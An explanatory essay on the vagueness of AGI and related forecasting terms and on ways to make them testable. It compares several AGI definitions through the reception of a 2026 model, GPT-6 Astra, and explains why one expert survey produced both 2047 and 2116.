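# Making AGI, transformative AI, takeoff and related forecasting terms testable

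## What makes a term about future AI vague, and what would make it testable?

People who forecast the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often predict dates for broad, loosely defined concepts, especially "artificial general intelligence", rather than for events that anyone could check. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, covers 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI systems. Six terms appear often in forecasts.

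Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with broad, roughly human-level ability, unlike "narrow" AI, which does one job, such as filtering spam. It has no agreed definition. Jasmine Sun's *agi (disambiguation)*, a short history of the term, traces its spread to 2002, when the researcher Ben Goertzel wanted a title for a book and a name for a new research community. The leading AI companies now name AGI as their goal. Survey researchers use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, uses it to mean unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had earlier used the same initials for something weaker, machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that brings about a change at least as large as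 the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky developed the idea at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Open Philanthropy funded work on the risks of such a change and did not want to assume that the AI causing it would have every human ability.

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. It should be a probability distribution, though in conversation people often give a single year. Takeoff is the passage from some level of advanced AI to a much higher one, and authors differ on where it starts, where it ends and what unit to measure it in. Its speed affects how much warning society would get. Comprehensive AI services is Eric Drexler's model of advanced AI as many services, each with a bounded task, rather than one unified agent. Such a world might never contain the single system that "AGI" seems to refer to.

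### Why the looseness began to matter

Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, argued in a 2026 essay that AGI is a "fuzzy cloud" of related concepts rather than a single one. The term worked well when AI was still far from all of them. In the early 2000s, every working system did one narrow job, so people could use "AGI" to mean something much more capable and much more general, and listeners understood.

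The finer distinctions between definitions matter because AI progress has been jagged, meaning that AI systems exceed experts at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy. Sun's example is that AI discovered new proteins before it could count the letter r in "strawberry". When progress is this uneven, a definition that requires AI to match people at fifty out of a hundred tasks may be met decades before one that requires ninety-five. It was reasonable to assume earlier that the distinctions would never matter, because if AI had climbed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimp and then a human, one system might have satisfied every definition at about the same time.

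Toner thinks today's best systems meet some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others'. Serious people claimed that AGI had arrived in April 2025, in December 2025 and in February 2026, while others put it a decade or more away. Three people can think they are discussing the same thing when one means OpenAI's o3 model with access to tools, another means an AI that could run civilization without humans, and a third means a conscious machine that works like a brain. She thinks the term stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, because ChatGPT was plainly general but below human level in most ways.

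This argument assumes that jaggedness will last. If future systems quickly overcame their weaknesses, they would meet the remaining definitions at about the same time, and the disagreement would fade. Nor does the argument apply to all vague words. Toner accepts "love" and "justice", and she thinks "superintelligence" (AI far smarter than humans in most or all ways) is still useful as a pointer because it remains far enough from present systems. Sun sees "AGI" more as a sign of a shared outlook than as a technical milestone, and expects to keep using it as shorthand for that outlook. The vagueness becomes a problem when someone attaches a year to the term and others plan around that year.

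### What a short definition leaves open

The phrase "AI that does most work as well as people" resembles several definitions in use, but nobody could say whether such AI existed without first settling at least seven questions.

| What the sentence leaves open | An easier event | A harder event |
|---|---|---|
| Which people? | A typical worker | The best professional in each field |
| Which work? | Computer work only | All paid work, nursing and plumbing included |
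| What share of it? | Just over half of tasks | Every task, or every whole occupation |
| At what cost? | Any cost | Less than the human wage |
| How reliably? | Success half the time | No more failures than a careful professional |
| One system or many? | A collection of specialized systems | A single system that does all of it |
| Where? | Once, in a developer's laboratory | In ordinary use across the economy |

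A small change in one of these settings can make a term describe a very different event. If every job consists of twenty tasks and AI can do nineteen of them, AI's share is 95 percent of tasks but zero percent of whole jobs. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to writing technical forecasting questions, warns that asking when AI could automate 100 percent of jobs is very different from asking about 99.999 percent, since some odd occupation ("underwater basket weaving") may remain unautomated for uninteresting reasons. A forecast for 100 percent therefore depends largely on when AI could automate such occupations.

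The same example allows the machine to cost up to 10,000 times as much as the employee. Under that rule, a system that charges $400,000 for an hour of work that a person does for $50 counts as able to automate the job, although no employer would buy it. Reliability also matters, because errors compound. If a piece of work has ten steps and a system gets each one right 90 percent of the time, independently, it finishes without a mistake in about 35 percent of attempts (0.9 to the tenth power). At 99 percent per step, it does so in about 90 percent. The phrase "as well as people" doesn't specify a success rate, so one forecaster could require success half the time and another nine times in ten, and they would be forecasting rather different machines.

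### Capability, deployment, transformation

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) has a separate framework for whether AI does the work in a laboratory or across an economy, because this question causes so much confusion. Language models drafted most of the report, for the policy research organization RAND, and the human team directed, checked and revised it. The framework is simple enough to judge on its merits.

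It separates three stages. Capability begins when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, where outsiders may be unable to verify it. Deployment begins when companies build the ability into widely used products and workflows. Transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labor markets, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale. Computer scientists typically forecast capability, and economists typically forecast transformation. So a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be correct. If so, the fifteen years between their dates are the time the technology takes to spread and reorganize work.

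How long that takes is disputed. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector followed two to four decades later. Sarma and colleagues point out, however, that software spreads almost instantly through the cloud, that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and that sufficiently capable AI might help with its own rollout. But ChatGPT's growth shows only how fast a capability can reach users. The delay with electricity came after adoption, while firms waited for the gains, so a count of users is poor evidence of whether that delay has shortened.

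The stage also matters for deciding when to act, because a dangerous capability can do harm before it is in wide use, whereas a retraining program can wait for signals from the labor market. Sarma and colleagues also cite wargames from 2024 in which the players' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they believed they had. Because both factors varied, the result does not isolate the effect of the definition.

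### The clairvoyant's question

Decision analysis, a discipline that helps people structure choices under uncertainty, has a check for such targets called the clarity test. Ronald Howard wrote in *Decision Analysis* (1988) that it "makes sure we know what we are talking about". An event passes if a clairvoyant with access to every future newspaper and instrument reading, but no judgment, could say whether it happened without asking what the forecaster meant. She must lack judgment because otherwise she could guess what the forecaster probably had in mind.

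The public forecasting site Metaculus has adopted the test. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* credit the test to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and give "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example of a question that does poorly on it. The clairvoyant could watch every action of every future AI and still not know what counts as a goal, or as supplying one. The guidelines recommend asking several narrower questions around the theme. In place of "Will the US decline as a world power?", they suggest asking whether the country will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050, whether the dollar will lose its status as the leading foreign exchange reserve currency, and whether public debt will rise above 200 percent of GDP.

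"AI that does most work as well as people by 2035" fails for the same reason. Repairing it takes three kinds of writing that people tend to run together:

- A *definition* states what the words mean. For instance: AI that does at least 80 percent of computer-based tasks as well as the median worker in the relevant job, for no more than that worker's wage.
- An *operationalization* replaces this with something observable. Examiners might draw 500 tasks at random from a public catalogue of occupations, give them to one AI system and to median workers, and have judges compare the results blind. The AI would have to match or beat the workers on at least 400 tasks, within the wage limit.
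- *Resolution criteria* are the rules for the verdict: which edition of the catalogue, who runs the trial, by what date, how the judges settle ties, and what happens if nobody pays for the trial.

Metaculus asks question writers to name authoritative sources, think through edge cases and supply a fallback in case a source disappears. It also normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about fifteen minutes to resolve, so it would normally reject one that depended on the 500-task trial unless someone else had already run the trial. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) describe writing and resolving questions as laborious, and note that earlier attempts to automate the work relied on recurring data such as weather and stock prices, which made the questions less varied and useful. They used AI research agents to write a more diverse set of 1,499 questions and to resolve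 them several months later. Resolving questions after a few months is easier than resolving AI forecasts that run over decades.

A question can pass the clairvoyant test and still be a bad one. In *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (2021), Gil distinguishes ambiguous questions, whose rules do not settle the outcome, from misaligned ones, whose rules settle it in a way that misses what the asker cared about. His example of ambiguity is a 2016 bet that by the end of 2021 a restaurant would regularly sell an item made primarily of a cultured animal product for under $100. As the deadline approached, the parties did not know what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant (one candidate was a test kitchen that at first gave the food away), and the arbiter they appointed was unsure of the verdict even after giving it. His example of misalignment is a market on whether North Korea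 would launch a missile. North Korea launched one, but the market resolved to "no" because the contract required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to comment.

AI questions are also prone to what *Best practices for question writing* calls a trivial pathway. Its example is a forecast of when a program will play the video game Angry Birds at superhuman level without hand-coded knowledge. Few people enter the annual competition, so the date depends mostly on whether anyone with money and skill takes an interest, rather than on progress in machine reasoning. The 500-task trial has the same weakness, because AI could be good enough to pass for years before anyone paid to run it.

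Gil argues that precise wording protects forecasters from an arbiter's whims, but that a looser question and a trusted arbiter may work better when nobody can find wording that is both precise and faithful to the question's purpose. He adds that ambiguity gets worse over longer horizons, because the world has more time to change in ways the question's writer did not foresee. This is a problem for AGI forecasts, many of which run for decades.

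### Replacing the word, or doing without it

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The inexact concept is the explicandum and its replacement is the explicatum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, lists four criteria for a good replacement, all of them matters of degree. It should be exact, similar enough to the old concept to keep its intended uses, and fruitful, meaning useful for stating laws or connecting with established theories. Among candidates that do equally well on those three criteria, the simplest is best. Carnap was willing to give up a good deal of similarity. For example, the everyday concept of a fish once included whales, but biologists did better with one that excluded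 them.

Carnap's analysis of the word "confirms" shows how an ambiguous term can undermine an argument. "Evidence E confirms hypothesis H" can mean that H is probable given E, so that P(H | E) exceeds some high threshold, or that E raises the probability of H, so that P(H | E) > P(H). If the threshold is 90 percent, evidence that raises a hypothesis from 1 percent to 5 percent confirms it only in the second sense, and evidence that lowers one from 99 percent to 95 percent confirms it only in the first. Carl Hempel had shown that some plausible principles about confirmation together imply that every hypothesis confirms every other. Carnap explained this result by arguing that some of the principles concern high probability and others concern a rise in probability.

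People can make the same mistake when arguing about AGI. "AGI is three years away" might be true of an AI that matches typical workers on most computer tasks. "AGI will make human labor unnecessary" might be true of an AI that does everything more cheaply than people can. Someone who accepts both sentences could wrongly conclude that human labor will be unnecessary in three years, because the sentences use "AGI" for different kinds of AI.

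Peter Strawson objected that explication changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap replied that many such problems came from imprecise language and vanish once the language improves. His reply is less convincing for forecasts than for metaphysics. A parent who asks whether her child will be able to find work in 2045 has a real question, even if she words it loosely, and a precise date for a benchmark score does not answer it. Gil's misaligned question is a practical example of Strawson's objection. Carnap's method does at least allow several replacements for one word, each for its own purpose, with none of them "correct". The Institute for Law & AI similarly separates definitions for building AI from definitions for studying its effects and for regulating it.

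Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Taboo Your Words* (2008) describes a simpler technique that needs no new concept. Both sides of an argument give up the disputed word and its synonyms and say what they mean some other way. The idea comes from a party game in which a player must, for example, get a partner to say "baseball" without using "bat", "pitch" or "base". *Rationalist Taboo*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, notes that philosophers have a parallel procedure called unpacking. The exercise helps expose what Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a verbal dispute, in which the parties agree on the relevant facts and differ only over how to describe them.

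Suppose two people disagree about whether a current system is AGI, and they restate their views without using that term. One says that the system writes software at an expert's level, and the other says that it could not run a business alone for a year. If each accepts the other's statement, they were arguing only about a label. If they disagree about whether any AI will run a business alone by 2030, their disagreement is factual and has a date by which it can be checked. Failing to define a term does not show that it is meaningless, though, because people use many sound concepts that they cannot spell out on demand.

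We also shouldn't expect clearer definitions to resolve most disagreements. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, thinks more philosophical disputes are substantive than Carnap did. Sarma and colleagues report that even with a shared definition, people with similar training who work in the same organizations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risks.

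## Which definitions of AGI are in use, and do they agree about GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and within days two prominent executives had said that AGI was here. People who define AGI differently were all judging the same system at the same time, so their definitions can be compared on a single case.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at the launch that people might eventually see Astra as the arrival of AGI. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, posted that "AGI has arrived". The Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'* reports that he also credited Nvidia's hardware, on which OpenAI had trained the model. Brockman replied that the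 AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", as quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

Neither man said what he meant by AGI. In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman had given Huang a definition, asking whether AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang replied that it already could, and noted that Fridman had not required the company to stay that valuable, according to Fortune (2026). Huang's September post did not mention this test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" but said it was "sort of" here, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*.

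So we can only check the claim against definitions that other people have written. Most of these measure paid work, how well a system performs tasks compared with people, its profile of mental abilities, or how efficiently it learns something new.

### Paid work: OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" rules out a tool that works well only while a person guides each step. "Outperform" means that matching people is not enough. "Most" presumably means more than half, but the definition doesn't specify how to measure the share of work.

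That omission can determine whether a system counts as AGI. Imagine an economy with 60 hours of cleaning at $15 an hour and 40 hours of programming at $60 an hour. An AI that does all the programming and none of the cleaning does 40 percent of the hours, but that work accounts for 73 percent of the wages ($2,400 of $3,300). It would be AGI if we count by wages but not if we count by hours.

An economic definition is attractive because it tracks AI's effect on work, which people care about. Sarma and colleagues use a similar definition in their report, but theirs accepts human-level work and puts less weight on autonomy. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects in Information Age that the charter contains a value judgment. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and unpaid care counts for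 little.

Earning money also doesn't show that a machine is intelligent. A machine can displace a worker because it is cheap, without matching the worker's mind. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being generally intelligent, and makes the same objection to a profit threshold that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered. Fridman's billion-dollar company criterion has this problem too, and is even narrower, because a business might succeed on a handful of skills.

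There is little evidence of how well Astra does paid work. OpenAI reports 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. Neither score measures what share of the economy's work Astra does better than people, and tests built from paid work cover only some occupations. Whether Astra meets the charter's definition is therefore an open question.

OpenAI has also described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Johnson objects that this doesn't specify which humans the systems must be smarter than, at what, or with what tools and memory.

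### Performance: how well, and across how many tasks?

Other definitions leave out economics and require AI to match people at cognitive tasks. Google DeepMind has used "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". The result depends on who picks the tasks, so a company can favor its own model by choosing tasks the model does well.

Researchers at Google DeepMind (Morris and colleagues, 2023) proposed a more careful version called "Levels of AGI". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) describes it as grading systems on two axes, depth and breadth. Depth is how well a system performs, and it has five levels tied to percentiles of human performance: emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. Breadth separates narrow systems from general ones. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman and narrow, while an early chatbot was general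 and not very good. The framework grades autonomy separately, so a system doesn't need to act on its own to reach a high level.

Rating systems by level is better than a single yes or no, but it still needs a rule for combining tasks. Suppose a system does better than 95 percent of people at translation, 80 percent at programming and 10 percent at planning a week of errands. Its rating is about the 62nd percentile if the scores are averaged, but the 10th if every task has to reach the required level. Morris and colleagues set out requirements for a future set of benchmarks but don't supply one that evaluators could run, so two careful evaluators could give the same system different levels.

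"Levels of AGI" rated the frontier language models of its time as "Emerging AGI". It considered "Competent AGI" the level closest to most earlier uses of the term, and said no public system had reached it. Nobody appears to have published a rating for Astra on this scale. Astra is clearly strong in some subjects, since it scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark. Rating it would still require comparing its performance on its weaker tasks with that of a human population.

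Some people think breadth alone is enough for AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, tells Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that "We got AGI when we started to have language", an argument he and Peter Norvig had made in 2023. A language model trains on one task, predicting the next word, but doing that well requires considerable knowledge of the world, and the model can then do things nobody trained it to do. On this view Astra is AGI, but so were models released years earlier, so there is no particular reason to announce AGI with Astra's release.

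Joscha Bach, a researcher who promoted the idea of AGI early on, disagrees. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and have read far less, yet still learn and reason better. He objects to how much data and computing power the models need, which neither axis of the DeepMind framework measures.

### A profile of mental abilities: the Hendrycks score

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Their test draws on psychometrics, the measurement of human mental abilities, and starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists built this theory from a century of test results by grouping tests on which the same people tend to do well. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains with a standard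 list of sixteen broad abilities. They left out six physical or sensory abilities, such as touch and smell, and built the domains from the rest.

Each domain is worth 10 percentage points, and a total of 100 percent means AGI. The points within a domain are split among narrower abilities, which evaluators can check by hand with the best tests they have. The table shows scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

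| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 of 2 for culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 2 of 4 for induction, 1 for adapting to unstated rules |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 3 of 4 for images, 2 for sound, 1 of 2 for combining them |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | All 10 |
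| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | All 4 for avoiding hallucinations, 2 of 6 for fluency |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 3 for visual reasoning and scanning, 2 of 4 for perception, 1 of 3 for generation |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 3 for speech sounds, rhythm and music, 1 of 3 for voice |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 of 10 one-point tests, including reaction time |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

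GPT-5 scored 57 percent overall, but its ability relative to a person varied widely between domains. It earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, language and mathematics, and 28 of the remaining 70. The three memory domains account for 22 of the 43 points it lost. It scored zero on every test of memory storage, which covers things people do without thinking, such as recalling the name of somebody they met yesterday.

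The total depends on the weights, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. They weighted the domains equally to favor breadth. If memory storage counted double, GPT-5 would have 57 points out of 110, or 52 percent. If it didn't count, the score would be 63 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a system could score 90 percent with a zero for memory storage and would then have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the score for each domain along with the total. The weights stop mattering only at 100 percent, where a system has full marks in every domain.

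Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100 percent represents someone who has mastered all the tested abilities, which is a higher bar than having a college degree. For example, a professor with a poor ear for music would lose a point.

The method has two other weaknesses. Evaluators grade the systems themselves, so different people may arrive at different scores, as Hendrycks and colleagues accept. The tests also come from research on people. Aguilera Briones observes that a test that reliably measures memory in humans may measure something else in a machine, depending on the machine's prompts and tools. For instance, a long context window (the text a model can take in at once) can make up for poor memory storage over an afternoon but not over several weeks. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they make systems look more general than they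 are.

Astra seems to have no score. In August 2026, the month before Astra's release, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### Learning something new: Chollet and the ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for. He thinks the other approaches measure the wrong thing. A system can become good at a task from a huge number of examples that its developers supply, so a high score may be weak evidence of how it would handle something unfamiliar. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests based on his work, counts a system as AGI if it can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human does.

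The tests are puzzles that people find easy and that a system should not be able to solve from memory. In 2025, the best competition entry scored 24 percent on the private problems of the second version, ARC-AGI-2. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games with no instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a way to win. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, without selecting for skill at puzzles, and people can solve all of them. It also counts actions, and the human baseline for each level is the median number taken by the players who finished it. This baseline is a little demanding because it leaves out everyone who gave up.

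Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3, and reports often quote only the higher one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7 percent with its Standard harness and 99.9 percent with its Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter, OpenAI's system also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations to fit the model's context window.

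| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |

Astra scored higher with the adapter at the lowest reasoning setting than with the Standard harness at the highest. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes this point and adds that a widely shared comparison was wrong. People compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent with that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

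Which score is fairer depends on the question being asked. A person playing the game remembers why she made her last move, but the Standard harness discards the model's reasons unless the model writes them down. OpenAI had complained about this before Astra came out. The two settings in its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) are the retained reasoning and the compression. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, which ARC Prize says a real AGI ought to cope with.

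I would put less weight on the 99.9 percent for another reason.

The software project Strands Agents reports scoring 99.95 percent with its own harness and Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model that scores 30.16 percent without a harness. If that result holds up, a nearly perfect score with a helpful harness does not distinguish Astra from an older competitor.

Astra's efficiency is more impressive. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games, but says it was wrong about frontier models.

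But whether Astra learns "as efficiently" as a person depends on what we count. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the $26,098 for Astra's best Standard run would have bought about 2,000 human attempts. The move count also starts when the game does, so it leaves out everything the model took in during training, which is Bach's objection.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It said at the test's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeats that the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most of the real world. Learning these games efficiently meets only one part of Chollet's definition, because "any skill a human can" includes much more than these games.

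### What people concluded about Astra

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), published a week after the launch, compares Astra's results, including the OpenAI figures above, with a long list of proposed tests. These range from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to converse like a person, to tests of whether a machine could do ordinary jobs. The evidence on Turing's game comes only from earlier GPT models. The society found strong results on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence but no direct evaluation of Astra on others. It also states that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted.

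It also warns against confusing Astra with another OpenAI model. At about the same time, OpenAI announced a proposed proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalize and check it. People who cite the proof as evidence that Astra is AGI are crediting Astra with the other model's work.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI who co-wrote the Hendrycks definition, called Huang's statement an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". He judged Astra by a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. The two had agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality, and Marcus thinks Astra manages one or two. That count is his own judgment, and he has a public position to defend. Before Astra, he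 had also argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that even good results across many benchmarks would not be enough, because real use had yet to show flexibility and reliability.

Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, confidently predicted that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do, which people can check. Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term AGI, has used Astra and finds that it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. That is a demanding standard, because most people could not do what Goertzel does.

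The consultancy Forrester reached the opposite verdict in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Its criteria, published in August 2025, require a system to teach itself, collaborate and build its own tools. Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts because he had helped to write one definition and then judged Astra by another list. Forrester also thinks some tasks on that list look more like superintelligence.

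Forrester's criteria are easy to meet, though writing them down a year in advance was good practice. A system at Forrester's first stage of AGI needs to work only within a specific domain and under close supervision, so it could qualify without being general or autonomous. Forrester also concedes that Astra's learning "dies with the run". The tool-building it cites happened in a separate ARC Prize experiment, where Astra had a sandbox for running code, and not in the runs that produced the two headline scores.

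| Definition or test | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Scores on computer tasks; no comparison with workers across the economy | Cannot yet be given |
| Better than people at a chosen set of tasks | Very high scores in mathematics and on ARC-AGI-3 | Yes, for anyone who accepts the chosen tasks |
| Levels of AGI, "Competent" or above | No published placement | Cannot yet be given |
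| Generality alone (Agüera y Arcas) | Astra is a general language model | Yes, but so were much earlier models |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 100 percent | No published score; GPT-5 had 57 percent | Cannot yet be given; probably no, if Astra keeps nothing it learns |
| Chollet and ARC Prize | 62.7 or 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, with fewer moves than people | Not established; ARC Prize makes no claim of AGI |
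| Marcus and Brundage, 8 of 10 tasks | Marcus counts one or two | No, on his count |
| Forrester, first stage | Tool-building, and learning within one session | Yes, on its own scoring |
| Fridman's $1 billion company | No known example | Not shown |

For the last row, Fortune (2026) quotes Luria, who calls the idea "a hypothetical" until somebody builds such a business with an AI model. The Hendrycks row would be the easiest gap to fill, because anyone with access to Astra and enough time could work through the tests and publish the profile. Testing the charter's definition would require a trial across a large part of the economy.

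### Scoring the definitions themselves

In June 2026, before Astra came out, Aguilera Briones graded the definitions instead of a model, judging how well each would work as a public standard that independent judges could agree a system had or hadn't met. Each definition received a high, partial or low mark on five criteria: whether it supplies a test, requires breadth, takes a position on autonomy, specifies whom to compare the system with, and keeps the same rule over time. A separate audit covered who had written each definition, who could change it, and who stood to gain from a verdict.

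The psychometric and skill-acquisition definitions did best, with high marks for their tests, their breadth and their comparison groups. OpenAI's charter got partial marks throughout. The loosest kind of definition, "better than people at many tasks", got a partial mark for its test and low marks for everything else. (Aguilera Briones treats the DeepMind levels as a separate family, with high marks for breadth and autonomy.)

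The next test was the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It held only under the loose performance definition. It could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence about labor, and it was not established under the psychometric and skill-acquisition definitions. The DeepMind levels put the systems at "Emerging". The phrase "a well-educated adult" makes the claim sound stronger than it is. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same phrase, but they require an AI to match such a person across all ten domains, while the claim requires only that it do better on many tasks.

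This result should be treated with caution because one person chose the definitions, sorted them into families, wrote the claim and did all the scoring, and nobody else has yet repeated the exercise. Aguilera Briones acknowledges this and does not call it a validation. The evidence also dates from 2024 and 2025, and part of it is now out of date. The claim was not certified under the skill-acquisition definition because the best entry had scored 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Astra's results on the harder, interactive ARC-AGI-3 remove that reason. The remaining reason is ARC Prize's own view that its tests cannot prove AGI.

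The marks would also change with the purpose. Aguilera Briones wanted a standard for public verdicts, but notes that a forecaster would favor definitions tied to measurable trends, and that someone guarding against danger would want a definition that triggers early, even if it sometimes raises false alarms.

### Would one good test settle it?

The philosopher W. B. Gallie described some concepts in politics, art and morality as essentially contested. People who use them competently keep disagreeing about where they apply, because they use the words to praise as well as to describe. Aguilera Briones thinks "intelligence" shares several features of these concepts, and predicts that more evidence about what AI can do will not end the argument alone. For example, someone who values learning and someone who values useful work could accept the same benchmark result and still disagree about which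 matters more.

Gallie also required the rival parties to recognize a common exemplar, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI has one. The human mind is the natural candidate, but the parties share it only loosely. Hendrycks and colleagues call humans the only existing example of general intelligence, while Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point" and Chollet cares about how people learn rather than how much they know.

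Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, blame the term's ambiguity for much unproductive debate and think a concrete test would help. Communities sometimes settle definitions by agreement. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. The vote did not depend on any dispute about Pluto's size or orbit, and most textbooks adopted the new definition.

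Astra's reception gives the contested view some support. ARC-AGI-3 was a well-designed test, and a model nearly solved it within six months of its launch, yet the argument over AGI continued as before. This evidence is weaker than it looks because ARC Prize had said from the start that the test could not settle the matter. A test that its designers had called sufficient for AGI would be a fairer trial. The Hendrycks score is one, since it defines 100 percent as AGI, but nobody has reported running it on Astra. Marcus, a co-author of the Hendrycks paper, used his own list of ten tasks instead, which is some reason to doubt that even the co-authors would treat the score as final.

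AI also has no equivalent of the astronomers' union, and the people who announce AGI often have money at stake. Huang sells AI chips, and Walsh says that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds. Such a stake makes rivals less willing to accept the claimant's definition, though it doesn't make the claim false.

The dispute may fade once a later system meets all of these definitions, but until then a single test probably can't end it. People can still test narrower questions, such as whether Astra can remember next week what it learned today, and those who disagree about what AGI means could accept the result.

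## Why did one expert survey give both 2047 and 2116?

People who define AGI differently can disagree about whether an existing system, such as GPT-6 Astra, is AGI. When they forecast future systems, a change of wording can move the date by decades. In October 2023, AI Impacts asked one group of researchers when machines would be able to outperform people at every task, and another group when machines would be able to do so in every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 for every task and by 2116 for every occupation.

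### Two events called HLMI

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the 2047 forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which it defines as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013 used the same term for a weaker condition, matching a typical person in most professions.

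Suppose machines could do 60 percent of professions as well as a typical practitioner, at twice the wage. They would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI but not that of Grace and colleagues, because they couldn't do the other 40 percent of professions, would only match people in the first 60 percent, and would cost more than human workers.

Machines that met the stricter definition would also meet the looser one, so a consistent forecaster can't give the looser event a later date. If someone plotted both surveys on one chart labeled "HLMI", the forecast could appear to jump to a later date even though nobody had changed their mind.

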